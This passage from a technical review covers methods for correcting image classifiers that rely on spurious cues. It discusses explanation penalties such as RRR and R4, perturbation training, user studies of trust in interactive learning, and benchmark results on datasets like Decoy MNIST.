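Corrections also work only if the model can learn the intended rule. Teso and Kersting tested this on the 5-by-5 pictures from Ross and colleagues, in which either the corners or the top row is enough to determine the class. They used corrections to try to steer two support vector machines toward one rule or the other. The corrections clearly worked on the machine that favours few nonzero weights but had little effect on the standard one.

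In all these tests, a program simulated the person giving feedback. It knew which components were irrelevant and marked every one that the explanation wrongly included. Simulated users are common in active learning, and most XIL experiments rely on them. Friedrich and colleagues also took their feedback from ready-made masks, though they tried faulty and sparse ones too. Such experiments can show whether a model responds to correct feedback, but not whether people would notice the problem and mark it properly.

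### How the sugar beet background came to light

Schramowski and colleagues found a shortcut that nobody had planted. They trained a network to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with *Cercospora beticola*, a fungus that causes leaf spots. They cut small discs from the leaves, laid them on agar, a nutrient jelly, and photographed them over five days with a hyperspectral camera, which records many wavelengths, including some beyond visible light. The dataset had 2,410 samples, 504 of them healthy. The network reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 99%. This looked suspicious because about half the infected samples had no visible spots.

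To find out how the network told infected samples from healthy ones, the researchers computed Grad-CAM heat maps for the test images and used software to sort similar maps, which fell into two groups. For healthy samples, the network relied on large areas of the leaf. For infected samples, it relied on the agar around the leaf, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements then showed that the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently from the agar under healthy ones. This difference was real, but it would not help the network classify plants in a field.

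A plant physiologist looked at the predictions and heat maps and decided that relying on the background was always wrong. The researchers turned this rule into a mask for every image that marked everything outside the leaf with a 1, and retrained the network with a Grad-CAM penalty. The new heat maps covered only leaf tissue and often highlighted the spots, but balanced accuracy fell to 95%.

The researchers had no images without the agar cue, so they made some by replacing the background of the test images with a uniform average colour.

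| Test images | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Background set to the average of non-leaf areas | 81% | 87% |
| Background set to the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The penalty clearly helped, since guessing would give 50%. But the corrected network also lost 8 to 13 points when the background changed. It may still have relied somewhat on the background, or the artificial images may have been too different from its training images.

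The same correction failed on ordinary colour images made from the same data. The researchers tried penalty strengths from 0.1 to 1,000, but the network never fully ignored the background. They explain that the corrected hyperspectral network mainly used wavelengths outside a normal camera's range. Without those wavelengths, the leaf provides less information, so the network loses more by ignoring the background.

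Of these experiments, this one comes closest to XIL with a real expert, but she made only one judgement after seeing the explanations, and software did the marking. Schramowski and colleagues describe the interaction as simulated. The study still supports inspecting a model's explanations, since a mask drawn up in advance might well have left out the agar.

### Correcting concepts instead of pixels

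Software could turn the physiologist's rule into masks because leaf and background occupy different pixels. Some other rules can't be turned into masks this way. Suppose every picture in a class contains a large cube, which is grey in all the training pictures. A network may learn to look for a large grey cube and fail when the cube is red. A mask would remove the cube's shape along with its colour, as with the coloured digits of Rieger and colleagues. The person wants to tell the network never to use this object's colour. Friedrich and colleagues mention a similar instruction about an object's shape as a possible form of feedback.

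*Right for the Right Concept* (2020) introduced a dataset for this problem, CLEVR-Hans, and a network that can take such corrections. In the network, Slot Attention separates a scene into objects, and a Set Transformer then classifies the scene from those objects. This lets an explanation refer to a property of an object, such as the colour of the cube. A person can mark that property as irrelevant in many images at once, and an added loss term trains the network not to rely on it. For a rule like the one about grey cubes, such a correction could replace thousands of masks.

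*Right for the Right Concept* reports that concept-based networks, which describe a scene by its objects, can also learn the misleading cues in CLEVR-Hans. Their advantage is that a person can name the cue and rule it out, but only if the cue is among the concepts the network recognises. Recognising the relevant concepts is much easier for cubes and spheres than for, say, features of a skin lesion.

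### What happens when people take part

Each of the studies with people discussed here covers only part of the loop. None had users repeatedly correct a neural network and see how its explanations changed after retraining.

EluciDebug, an email sorter that Kulesza and colleagues presented in 2015, lets users correct a naive Bayes classifier, which combines a starting probability for each category with a separate contribution from each word. The screen shows how much each word counts towards "work" or "personal", and users can raise or lower these weights. They choose which emails to act on and stop when they are happy with the results. According to Teso and colleagues, EluciDebug helped its users understand the system better and adapt it to their needs more quickly. Users can change a word's weight directly, as the pneumonia team could with the weight for asthma in logistic regression. A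 deep network has no such weight, so correcting it requires a penalty or counterexamples.

Kulesza and colleagues also set out principles for this kind of system, including that it should always honour feedback, make changes easy to undo and show users what their feedback did. These three are hard to meet when XIL is used with a neural network, because the model may keep using a marked cue despite a soft penalty, undoing a correction generally means training again, and the main sign that feedback had an effect is another heat map.

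Teso and Kersting gave a questionnaire about trust to 17 undergraduates on a deep learning course. The students watched a simulated model learn to classify 3-by-3 black-and-white images, where an image was positive if its two top corners were white. They saw three sessions of five images each. The model's predictions were the same in every session, wrong for the first three images and right for the last two. Only the explanations differed. The table gives the share of students who answered yes to each question afterwards.

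| Explanations in the session | Did it learn to classify correctly? | Did it learn the right rule? | Would you like to check ten more images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | 82% |
| Correct from the fourth image on | 77% | 65% | 71% |
| Wrong throughout | 29% | 12% | 41% |

Wrong explanations made students doubt even the model's accuracy, although its record had not changed. The study had only 17 students, so each one accounts for almost six percentage points. Every student also saw all three sessions, so earlier sessions may have influenced later answers. The students only judged explanations and did not correct anything.

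Schramowski and colleagues repeated the idea in a larger online study with 106 people, who each saw one version with 30 images. The simulated model's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% as the study progressed. People who saw wrong explanations trusted the model significantly less by the end than those who saw correct explanations or none. Correct explanations did not produce significantly more overall trust than no explanations. Again, the participants made no corrections.

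Correcting a model may itself affect users' trust in it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), 153 crowd workers reviewed 90 images in which a supposed AI system had drawn boxes around faces. Everyone said whether each result was right. One group also had to delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones, and was told that the system would learn from these corrections between rounds. In fact, the researchers had prepared all the boxes by hand, and no learning took place. They made the accuracy rise, fall or stay at 80%, with 18 errors in total in each case.

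People who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected corrections to raise trust when the system improved. They suspect that fixing mistakes makes them more memorable. The effect was modest, explaining about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. These participants corrected the system's output boxes, so the study did not test corrections to explanations.

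In a follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) first returned to the face task with 107 people, reusing some of the earlier data, but separated the effect of drawing boxes from that of being told the system would update. Neither had a significant effect on trust, although people who drew boxes were more inclined to think the system had got worse. The abstract's claim that feedback lowered trust rests on the 2020 study.

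Honeycutt and colleagues then ran two experiments with a naive Bayes classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that counted most. They had reversed the weights of "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture", so that these words counted as evidence for history. Some participants only reviewed the results, some also corrected labels and rated the words, and some replaced the listed words with better ones. Among 144 crowd workers and 94 students, the kind of feedback made no significant difference to trust or perceived accuracy. The researchers think people resent fixing obvious errors more than adjusting something open to opinion. That is plausible, but the text task also included explanations and the face task did not, so we can't tell from these experiments which difference mattered.

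More troubling for XIL, participants in every group of the text experiments thought the classifier became more accurate from the first round to the last, although its accuracy stayed at 80% and it ignored every correction. In the face task, people who had been told that the system was learning gave an average of 4.7 out of 7 when asked whether it used their feedback correctly. Teso and Kersting had hoped that users could watch the explanations change and see whether the model "gets it". People who can't tell an updated model from an unchanged one can't judge that well, so deciding when to end the loop requires a test on data without the cue.

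## What a small gradient proves, and what it does not

RRR penalises the input gradient only at the training examples, and a single feature is enough to show the gap this leaves. Let $x$ be 1 for photographs with a source tag and 0 for photographs without one. Suppose a model's output depends on the tag through

$$g(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3 .$$

The gradient is $g'(x) = 6x(1-x)$, which is zero at both 0 and 1. Every training photograph either has a tag ($x = 1$) or doesn't ($x = 0$), so the penalty is zero on every example, however large $\lambda_1$ is. But adding a tag moves the output from 0 to 1, so the model still relies completely on the shortcut.

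Training can push a network towards a curve like this. The labels favour different outputs for tagged and untagged photographs, the penalty favours a flat slope at each photograph, and an S-shaped curve satisfies both. Nor does it take a cubic. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise, and two such units are enough:

$$r(x) = 2\max(0,\, x - 0.25) - 2\max(0,\, x - 0.75).$$

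This ramp stays at 0 until $x = 0.25$, climbs to 1 at $x = 0.75$ and is flat after that.

Methods that compare two inputs do better here. The input gradient describes what happens when the tag gets 1% fainter, which is not the change that matters to people deploying the model. Integrated gradients with an untagged baseline give the tag a score of 1, the full difference in output, and CAIPI's counterexamples replace the tag itself. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) cites a broader result by Bilodeau and colleagues that, without further assumptions about the data or the learning algorithm, common attribution methods are no better than random guessing at inferring how a model would behave on changed inputs.

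### When zero gradients are enough

Smoothness is one such assumption. Suppose the slope is zero at 0 and at 1, and the second derivative never exceeds $M$ in size. Between the two values, the slope can be at most $M$ times the distance to the nearer end, so the output can change by at most $M/4$. A curve that goes from 0 to 1 therefore needs a second derivative of size at least 4 somewhere, and the cubic's reaches 6. If $M$ were below 0.4, the tag could change the output by no more than 0.1.

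Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, make this argument for Gaussian processes, a statistical method that treats the unknown function as random and favours smooth ones. Their task has two features, of which the second, $x_2$, is the shortcut. The similarity between two inputs is

$$k(x, \tilde{x}) = \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)^2}{s_i^2}\Big),$$

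where $s_i$ is a length scale: the larger it is, the more slowly the function varies with feature $i$. Let $\rho$ be the average of $1/s_i^2$ under the prior, so that a small $\rho$ means very smooth functions. Heo and colleagues require the gradient with respect to $x_2$ to be exactly zero at every training point. Their Theorem 1 states that changing the shortcut by $\Delta$ still changes the fitted function by at least

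$$f(x + [0, \Delta]) - f(x) \;\geq\; 2\Delta\rho\;\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6 + \Delta\, x_1^2x_2^5\big),$$

where $\Theta$ gives the rate of growth and leaves out constants. The only way to make this small everywhere is to make $\rho$ small.

The theorem is less general than it looks. If every training label is 0, the fitted function is 0 everywhere, so changing the shortcut doesn't change the output for any $\rho$. The right-hand side therefore can't be positive for every dataset. The proof also multiplies inequalities by terms whose sign depends on the data. The curvature calculation above supports the same conclusion without these problems.

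Heo and colleagues also analyse a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Zero gradient at a training example means that the active units' contributions to the gradient cancel out. When the shortcut changes, other units switch on or off, and the new set's contributions need not cancel. The output can then change by an amount that grows with the size of the weights. In the ramp example, both units are off at 0, only one is on between 0 and 1, and both are on and cancel at 1.

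Weight decay smooths the network by shrinking its weights, but it does this for every feature, including the core ones. A Gaussian process can have a separate length scale for the shortcut, but a deep network has no such setting. Heo and colleagues trained a small network on two-dimensional data with the gradient penalty and no weight decay. The decision boundary did not depend on the shortcut close to each training point but curved in between, and only strong weight decay straightened it.

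Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, found the same dependence by accident. They varied the share of training images with masks, expecting accuracy to fall as masks became scarce. For several methods, including RRR, worst-group accuracy on decoy digits hardly moved, while changing the weight decay made a large difference. They suspect that weight decay may mainly control reliance on shortcuts in many earlier results, or at least be indispensable to those results. Any comparison that tunes weight decay for one method but not another is therefore hard to interpret.

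The training procedure can also make a model somewhat smoother. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) derives conditions under which a sufficiently large learning rate favours models with lower curvature with respect to the input, so their gradients change less as the input changes. Like weight decay, this effect does not specifically target the features that people have marked.

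### Training on changed inputs

Heo and colleagues propose dropping the gradient and changing the marked features directly. The model should give the right label whatever those features contain. With $A_n$ as the mask for example $n$ and $\odot$ for multiplying entry by entry, training minimises

$$\sum_n \Big[\ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \alpha \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty \leq \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + \epsilon \odot A_n), y_n\big)\Big].$$

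The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, is the highest loss that can result from moving each marked feature by up to $\kappa$. The exact maximum is too hard to compute for a neural network, so the paper compares three approximations.

**Avg-Ex** replaces the worst case by an average. For each training image, the software makes several copies, adds random noise to the marked pixels only, and averages the loss over the copies. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* had already used this method. It is simple, but with weak noise it is close to a gradient penalty. For squared error and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on one feature, the average loss is approximately

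$$(f - y)^2 + \sigma^2\big[(f')^2 + (f - y)f''\big],$$

which is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the gradient and a term for the curvature. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) reports a similar equivalence for a classifier that receives noise along the shortcut directions of a learned representation. On the cubic, at $x = 0$ with label 0, every added term vanishes. Weak noise therefore has the same blind spot as RRR, and only noise strong enough to carry the feature well away from its training value can expose the reliance.

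**PGD-Ex** searches for small changes to the marked pixels that raise the model's loss. PGD stands for projected gradient descent, which researchers mostly use to find small changes that fool a classifier. Each step computes how the loss depends on the marked pixels, moves them in the direction that raises it, and pulls back any pixel that has moved further than $\kappa$. After seven steps, the model is trained on the altered image. Heo and colleagues saw little benefit from more steps. The search can get stuck before it finds the worst change, so a low loss on the images it finds does not rule out a higher loss on others within the same limit.

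**IBP-Ex** bounds how much the model's output can change when the marked features vary within a set range. It uses interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces each marked feature with an interval from $x - \kappa$ to $x + \kappa$ and computes the resulting lower and upper bounds layer by layer. Suppose a unit computes $2c - 3x$, where the core feature $c$ is 1 and the tag $x$ ranges from 0 to 1. Its value lies between −1 and 2, and after a ReLU between 0 and 2. At the last layer, the method takes the lower bound on the correct class's score and the upper bound on every other class's score, and trains on those. If the correct class still scores highest, no change to the marked features within the range can alter the prediction.

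IBP's bounds can be too wide because it does not track how units depend on each other. If two units both equal $x$, which lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but IBP gives it a range from −1 to 1. Such errors build up from layer to layer. Heo and colleagues recommend IBP-Ex only for networks with fewer than four layers, and they widen the intervals gradually during training. However, IBP-Ex trains faster than PGD-Ex. On skin-lesion images, IBP-Ex took 2.2 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as RRR at 2.3 times, while PGD-Ex took 4.9 times as long.

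Theorem 2 of Heo and colleagues gives a limit for training of this kind, again for a Gaussian process:

$$|f(x + [0, \Delta]) - f(x)| \;\leq\; 2\,C\,\rho\,\Delta_{\max} f_{\max}.$$

Here $f_{\max}$ is the largest output, and $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance, along the shortcut, from any input to the nearest training point. Training has covered an input if the model's loss there is below a small threshold, and $C$ is the largest distance, along the shortcut, from any input to the nearest covered one. $C$ is zero if training has covered every input, and 0.4 if it has covered only the values within 0.1 of 0 and 1, because a half-present tag, at 0.5, is 0.4 away from the nearest covered value.

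Smoothness still appears in this formula, as $\rho$, but a developer now has a second way to reduce the limit and can leave the core features alone. The limit cannot quite reach zero, because a loss below the threshold still allows small differences that the formula omits. The range $\kappa$ also has to suit the cue. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the cubic's output changes by only 0.028 from its value at either end, which would barely affect the loss.

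### When the cue has many copies

A coloured patch covers hundreds of pixels, and each of them gives away the label. Heo and colleagues show in their Proposition 1 what this does to Avg-Ex. A linear model predicts a number $y$ from $D + 1$ features. The first $D$ are irrelevant but equal $y$ exactly in the training data. The last is relevant but noisy, with variance $1/K$ around $y$. If the software adds noise of variance 1 to the irrelevant features, the fitted weights are

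$$w_{\text{irrelevant}} = \frac{1}{D + K} \;\text{ each}, \qquad w_{\text{relevant}} = \frac{K}{D + K}.$$

With one irrelevant feature and $K = 10$, the relevant feature gets a weight of 0.91. With 90 irrelevant features, it gets only 0.1, while the irrelevant features get 0.01 each and 0.9 in total. The irrelevant features are copies of $y$ with independent noise, so averaging all 90 removes most of the noise and gives an estimate of $y$ with variance 1/90, compared with 1/10 for the relevant feature.

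Heo and colleagues treat this as a general weakness of training on changed inputs when there are many irrelevant features, and as a reason to add a gradient penalty. The example supports a narrower claim. Random noise mostly cancels, so with 90 weights of 0.01 it typically shifts the output by about 0.095. The worst change moves all 90 features by 1 in the same direction and shifts the output by 0.9. This worst case is easy to find in a linear model, so PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex would not have the problem. Heo and colleagues have in mind the harder search in a deep network, but the proposition does not cover it.

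The example also gives no reason to prefer the gradient penalty to added noise. In a linear model with squared error, adding noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the marked features has the same effect as penalising their squared gradients with strength $\sigma^2$. An RRR-style penalty of strength 1 would therefore leave the relevant feature with the same weight of 0.1. Increasing either the penalty strength or the noise variance to 1,000 would raise that weight to 0.99. A model can keep any squared penalty small by spreading its reliance over many pixels, and the remedy in this case is a stronger penalty of either kind.

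Measurements on real networks are better evidence for combining the two. Heo and colleagues used a difficult version of the decoy digits, in which half of each image reveals the label. With the gradient penalty, the typical gradient in the irrelevant half was only 0.0023 but still 26% as large as in the relevant half, which suggests that the penalty had flattened the model everywhere. With IBP-Ex, the gradient in the irrelevant half was 6.7 but only 5% as large as in the relevant half. Training with both terms lowered both figures and raised accuracy far above what either method reached alone. Compared with ordinary training, the combination took 3.5 times as long with IBP-Ex and 7 times as long with PGD-Ex.

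### R4: a small gradient everywhere nearby

R4, short for "robustly right for the right reasons", is the method that Ghitu and colleagues propose. It keeps the gradient penalty but applies it to a whole region around each example:

$$L = \sum_n \Big[\ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \lambda \max_{\lVert\xi\rVert < r} \big\lVert A_n \odot \nabla_x f(x_n + A_n \odot \xi)\big\rVert\Big].$$

The term inside the maximum is the size of the gradient on the marked features after a change of up to $r$ in those features. In the opening example, with $r = 0.1$ and values kept between 0 and 1, the largest gradient near $x = 0$ is $6 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.54$, at $x = 0.1$. The penalty is no longer zero, so training pushes toward a flatter curve.

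As before, nobody can compute the exact maximum for a large network, so three methods approximate it. Rand-R4 changes the marked features at random several times and keeps the largest value it finds, which requires one forward and one backward pass per sample. Adv-R4 searches for a large value step by step, as PGD-Ex does for a large loss. Both can miss the true maximum. Cert-R4 carries intervals forward through the network and then back through the gradient calculation, which yields a range for every entry of the gradient. Its value is never below the true maximum but is usually well above it. Each interval operation takes at most four times as much computation as the ordinary one. Ghitu and colleagues found that Cert-R4's accuracy dropped quickly when they changed the size of the network they had tuned it for.

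### Does the argument for R4 hold?

The basic case for R4 needs only the mean value theorem. If the gradient on the marked features is no larger than $b$ throughout the region, and $v$ is a change to those features that stays inside it, then

$$|f(x + v) - f(x)| \leq b\,\lVert v \rVert .$$

The output changes by at most the largest marked gradient times the size of the input change. Ghitu and colleagues instead expand the function to second order and get a bound of $b\,r\,(1 + r/2)$. They argue that a limit on the gradient also limits the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, but this is not true in general. Between 0 and 0.1, the cubic's gradient never exceeds 0.54, but its second derivative at 0 is 6. The version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* still includes this step.

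Their final inequality is still true because it is looser than the one from the mean value theorem. But they also object that combining IBP-Ex with RRR overlooks the second-order term. This objection fails because IBP-Ex limits the output itself over the whole region, which covers effects of every order.

A second comparison, for linear models with $k$ irrelevant features, has a similar flaw. Ghitu and colleagues derive a limit on the irrelevant weights that grows with $\sqrt{k}$ for IBP-Ex but not for R4. The $\sqrt{k}$ comes from bounding each weight separately. Moving all the irrelevant features together, in proportion to their weights, gives a limit without it. R4 has no proven theoretical advantage over training on changed inputs, although it does react more strongly to the cubic when the region is small.

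A more practical concern is that the algorithms do not match the objective. As written, all three versions for images measure how much the gradient changes within the region, $\lVert\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\rVert$, rather than how large it is. A model that depends on the tag linearly, $f(x) = x$, has a gradient of 1 everywhere, so its penalty is zero even though it relies on the tag completely. Ghitu and colleagues state that a small enough value from Cert-R4 guarantees that neither the prediction nor the gradient responds to the marked features, but the claim about the prediction is false for this model. Their version for text uses the gradient itself, so the formulas for images may misdescribe what they ran. Implementing R4 according to the stated objective would fix the problem. Adding the RRR penalty would also fix it, because a small gradient at the example and a small change around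 it together imply a small gradient throughout the region.

The table compares these quantities for three curves that each raise the output from 0 to 1 when the tag appears. Each figure is the maximum within the given distance of a training value, with the tag kept between 0 and 1.

| Quantity | Straight line | Cubic | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the training values (RRR) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
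| Change in output, within 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.028 | 0 |
| Gradient, within 0.1 (R4's objective) | 1 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Change in gradient, within 0.1 (R4's formulas for images) | 0 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Change in output, within 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient, within 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Change in gradient, within 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |

With a radius of 0.1, every method misses the ramp, including R4. A limit on the gradient restricts how much the output can change when a tag appears or disappears only if the radius is at least 0.5, so that the regions around 0 and 1 meet. For a cue that is either present or absent, the radius matters more than the choice between these methods.

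### How much training data a constraint saves

Pukdee and colleagues study a different benefit, which is whether explanation constraints let a model learn from fewer labelled examples. They describe a constraint by a loss $\phi(h, x)$ that is zero if model $h$ satisfies it at input $x$. For a mask, $\phi$ could be the size of the gradient on the marked features. If a model satisfies the constraint at $k$ annotated inputs, then with probability at least $1 - \eta$ its average $\phi$ on new inputs is at most

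$$\varepsilon_k = 2R_k(\mathcal{G}) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\eta)}{2k}}.$$

The set $\mathcal{G}$ consists of the functions $\phi(h, \cdot)$ that the available models can produce. Its Rademacher complexity $R_k$ measures how well these functions can match random noise on $k$ examples. With 1,000 annotated inputs and $\eta = 0.05$, the second term is about 0.05, but the first term can be much larger for a flexible network. The annotated inputs don't need labels.

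This result says nothing against the cubic, which also satisfies the constraint on new photographs from the same source.

The main theorem concerns a model $h$ with the lowest training error on $n$ labelled examples among those whose average $\phi$ on the annotated inputs is at most $\tau$. Its error on new data satisfies

$$\text{err}(h) \leq \text{err}\big(h^*_{\tau - \varepsilon_k}\big) + 2R_n\big(\mathcal{H}_{\tau + \varepsilon_k}\big) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\eta)}{2n}}.$$

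$\mathcal{H}_{\tau + \varepsilon_k}$ is the set of models that roughly satisfy the constraint, and $h^*_{\tau - \varepsilon_k}$ is the best model that satisfies a slightly stricter version. A constraint leaves fewer models to choose from, which lowers the second term. It may also exclude the most accurate model, which raises the first. When the data contain a shortcut, the constraint is supposed to exclude that model. But the theorem measures error on data from the same source as the training data, so in the earlier example of waterbirds and landbirds, switching from the background to the bird would raise the measured error by five points.

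Pukdee and colleagues calculate the saving for linear models whose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions. Here the constraint is that the model's weights point in nearly the same direction as those of a known reference model, within an angle $a$. If the weights have length at most $B$, then

$$R_n \leq \frac{B}{\sqrt{n}}\Big(q\sin a + \frac{1 - q}{2}\Big), \qquad q = \text{erf}\Big(\frac{\sqrt{d}\,\sin a}{\sqrt{2}}\Big),$$

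where erf is the error function from statistics. Without the constraint, the standard limit is $B/\sqrt{n}$. For 100 features and an angle of 10 degrees, the bracket is about 0.2. Since the limit shrinks with the square root of $n$, the constrained model needs about 25 times fewer labelled examples to reach the same value.

Few annotators could supply such a constraint, because it fixes the approximate weight of every feature. A mask gives much less information. In the same setting, forcing the weights of $m$ marked features to zero multiplies the standard limit by $\sqrt{(d - m)/d}$. The number of labelled examples needed therefore falls by the fraction of features marked, so marking 5 of 100 features saves 5% of the examples. For a small cue such as a tag, the saving in data is a weak reason to collect masks.

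## Controlled experiments with known cues

The proofs cover simple models, and a trained network can behave differently. To test the methods on networks, researchers usually plant a cue in the images. The program that adds the cue also produces an exact mask for every image. It can randomise the cue in the test images, so that a fall in accuracy shows how much a network relied on the cue. Researchers can also train the same network on data without the cue to see how well it does without a shortcut. These checks are rarely possible with natural shortcuts. For example, Schramowski and colleagues had to paint over the background of the sugar beet leaf images to get test images without the agar cue.

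### The 2017 experiments

The best-known dataset with a planted cue is Decoy MNIST, which Ross and colleagues made from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. They put a square of 4 by 4 pixels in a random corner of each image. In the training images, the square's shade was 255 − 25*y* for the digit *y*, so a 0 had a white square and a 9 had a dark grey one. In the test images, the shade was random.

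On plain digits, their small network reached 98% accuracy in training and 96% in testing. With the squares added, training accuracy rose to 99.6% and test accuracy fell to 55%. A network that relied only on the squares would have scored about 10% in testing, so this one evidently relied on both the square and the digit. When Ross and colleagues masked the square in every training image and applied the RRR penalty, test accuracy returned to its level on plain digits.

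Iris-Cancer does the same with a table of numbers. Each of its 100 rows joins 30 measurements of a breast tumour to four measurements of an iris flower, and the species of the flower always matches the diagnosis. Over 350 random splits into training and test rows, accuracy without the penalty averaged 92%, but it fell to 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test rows. With the penalty, removing them left accuracy almost unchanged. The flower measurements are irrelevant in every row, so deleting those four columns would also have worked. The experiment shows that the penalty works on tabular data, but it doesn't show a need for a separate mask for each row.

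In Ross and colleagues' experiments with 5-by-5 colour pictures, it took about 1,000 pictures annotated with masks, or 5% of the data, to move a network from the corner rule to the top-row rule. With fewer masks or a weaker penalty, the network often used a mixture of the two rules. But 50 annotated pictures were enough if some of them appeared in every batch, the group of 256 pictures used for one training step. If the 50 were scattered at random, there would be less than one per batch on average, and many steps would have no penalty. Developers with few masks can also include some in every batch without annotating more pictures.

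With the same pictures, masks could reduce the amount of training data needed. When the mask covered every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 pictures, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. However, that mask covered 21 of the 25 pixels, far more than a mask for a small cue would. Masking the corners instead, which forces the network to learn the top-row rule, lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. Ross and colleagues suggest the top-row rule is harder to learn because three pixels can all differ in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only four.

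### Six methods on the same squares

Friedrich and colleagues compared the five penalties described earlier and CAIPI's counterexamples on Decoy MNIST and Decoy Fashion-MNIST, which adds the same kind of square to clothing photographs. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

| Training | Digits, test | Clothing, training | Clothing, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on images without squares | 98.8% | 98.7% | 89.1% |
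| Ordinary, with squares | 78.9% | 99.5% | 58.3% |
| RRR | 98.8% | 98.7% | 89.4% |
| RRR-G | 97.4% | 90.2% | 78.6% |
| RBR | 99.1% | 96.6% | 87.6% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 89.8% | 76.7% |
| HINT | 96.6% | 99.0% | 58.2% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 99.1% | 87.7% |

On the digits, every method recovered most of the lost accuracy. The results varied more on the clothing photographs. RRR, RBR and counterexamples came close to the accuracy of a network trained without the squares, RRR-G and CDEP recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy, and HINT recovered none.

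Training accuracy suggests that these shortfalls have different causes. HINT's network fitted 99.0% of the training photographs but failed when the squares were random, as an ordinarily trained network did, so it was still using the squares. The RRR-G and CDEP networks fitted only about 90% of the training photographs, even though the squares could have helped them. Their penalties apparently made it harder to learn about clothing as well as squares. All these figures are somewhat too high because Friedrich and colleagues chose each penalty's strength using accuracy on the test images.

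### Wrong-reason scores

Accuracy reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on the test images, so Friedrich and colleagues also measured the attributions directly. To compute their wrong-reason score, they drop the negative values from an attribution map and rescale the rest. The score is the share of pixels in the marked square whose attribution exceeds a threshold, which can be the average over all test maps. The next table shows the scores on the clothing photographs under three attribution methods.

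| Training | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.0% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| RRR | 0.0% | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| RRR-G | 2.1% | 4.6% | 38.1% |
| RBR | 6.0% | 16.0% | 34.9% |
| CDEP | 15.9% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| HINT | 29.4% | 27.8% | 51.4% |
| Counterexamples | 8.1% | 24.4% | 31.1% |

RRR has the lowest score under input gradients, and RRR-G has the lowest under Grad-CAM. Each method penalises the attribution on which it scores lowest, so these results mainly confirm that training reduced the penalty. LIME is a better check because none of the methods penalises it. Every method lowered the LIME score, and RRR lowered it most, so the effect extends beyond the penalised attribution.

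Even so, LIME highlighted over a quarter of the square for the RRR network, whose accuracy matched that of a network trained without squares. The RRR network may still rely on the square in a way that accuracy doesn't reveal, or LIME may highlight squares that don't affect the network's predictions. The LIME score of a network trained without squares would help decide between these explanations, but Friedrich and colleagues do not report it. CDEP gives another reason for caution about these scores, since it raised accuracy by 18 points while its Grad-CAM score rose slightly.

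The researchers also looked at 200 random maps for each combination of training method and attribution method, and found that the attribution methods often contradicted each other. On the digits, Grad-CAM did not visibly highlight the square for the network with ordinary training, even though the square had lowered that network's accuracy by 20 points. Someone checking the network with Grad-CAM alone could easily have missed the shortcut.

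### Half masks and wrong masks

People will not mark every cue exactly, so Friedrich and colleagues repeated the comparison with worse masks. Half masks covered half of the square (or, for HINT, half of the object). Arbitrary masks covered a small rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom edge, away from both the square and the object. Empty masks marked nothing. The table gives the change in test accuracy relative to ordinary training, in percentage points, for digits and then clothing.

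| Method | Correct masks | Half masks | Arbitrary masks | Empty masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | 19.9 / 31.1 | 19.6 / 24.2 | 3.3 / 1.4 | 1.0 / 1.3 |
| RRR-G | 18.5 / 20.3 | 9.5 / 12.4 | −4.2 / 7.9 | 1.8 / 0.5 |
| RBR | 20.2 / 29.3 | 17.2 / 16.0 | −22.1 / −37.3 | 1.5 / 1.4 |
| CDEP | 18.2 / 18.4 | 17.9 / 16.8 | 17.8 / 12.2 | 3.5 / 6.0 |
| HINT | 17.7 / −0.1 | 17.7 / 21.0 | 4.1 / −3.2 | −0.4 / −2.3 |
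| Counterexamples | 20.0 / 29.4 | 6.7 / 3.4 | 0.3 / −1.2 | 0.2 / −0.4 |

An arbitrary mask contains no information about the cue, so a method that works by following people's marks should gain nothing from it. CDEP gained 17.8 points on the digits from arbitrary masks and 18.2 from correct ones. On the clothing photographs, its gain from arbitrary masks was about two thirds of its gain from correct ones. Most of CDEP's improvement therefore cannot come from the masks' information about the squares, and Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the method fails a basic sanity check. The penalty, at a strength of 1,000,000, may restrain the network in a general way that also weakens the shortcut.

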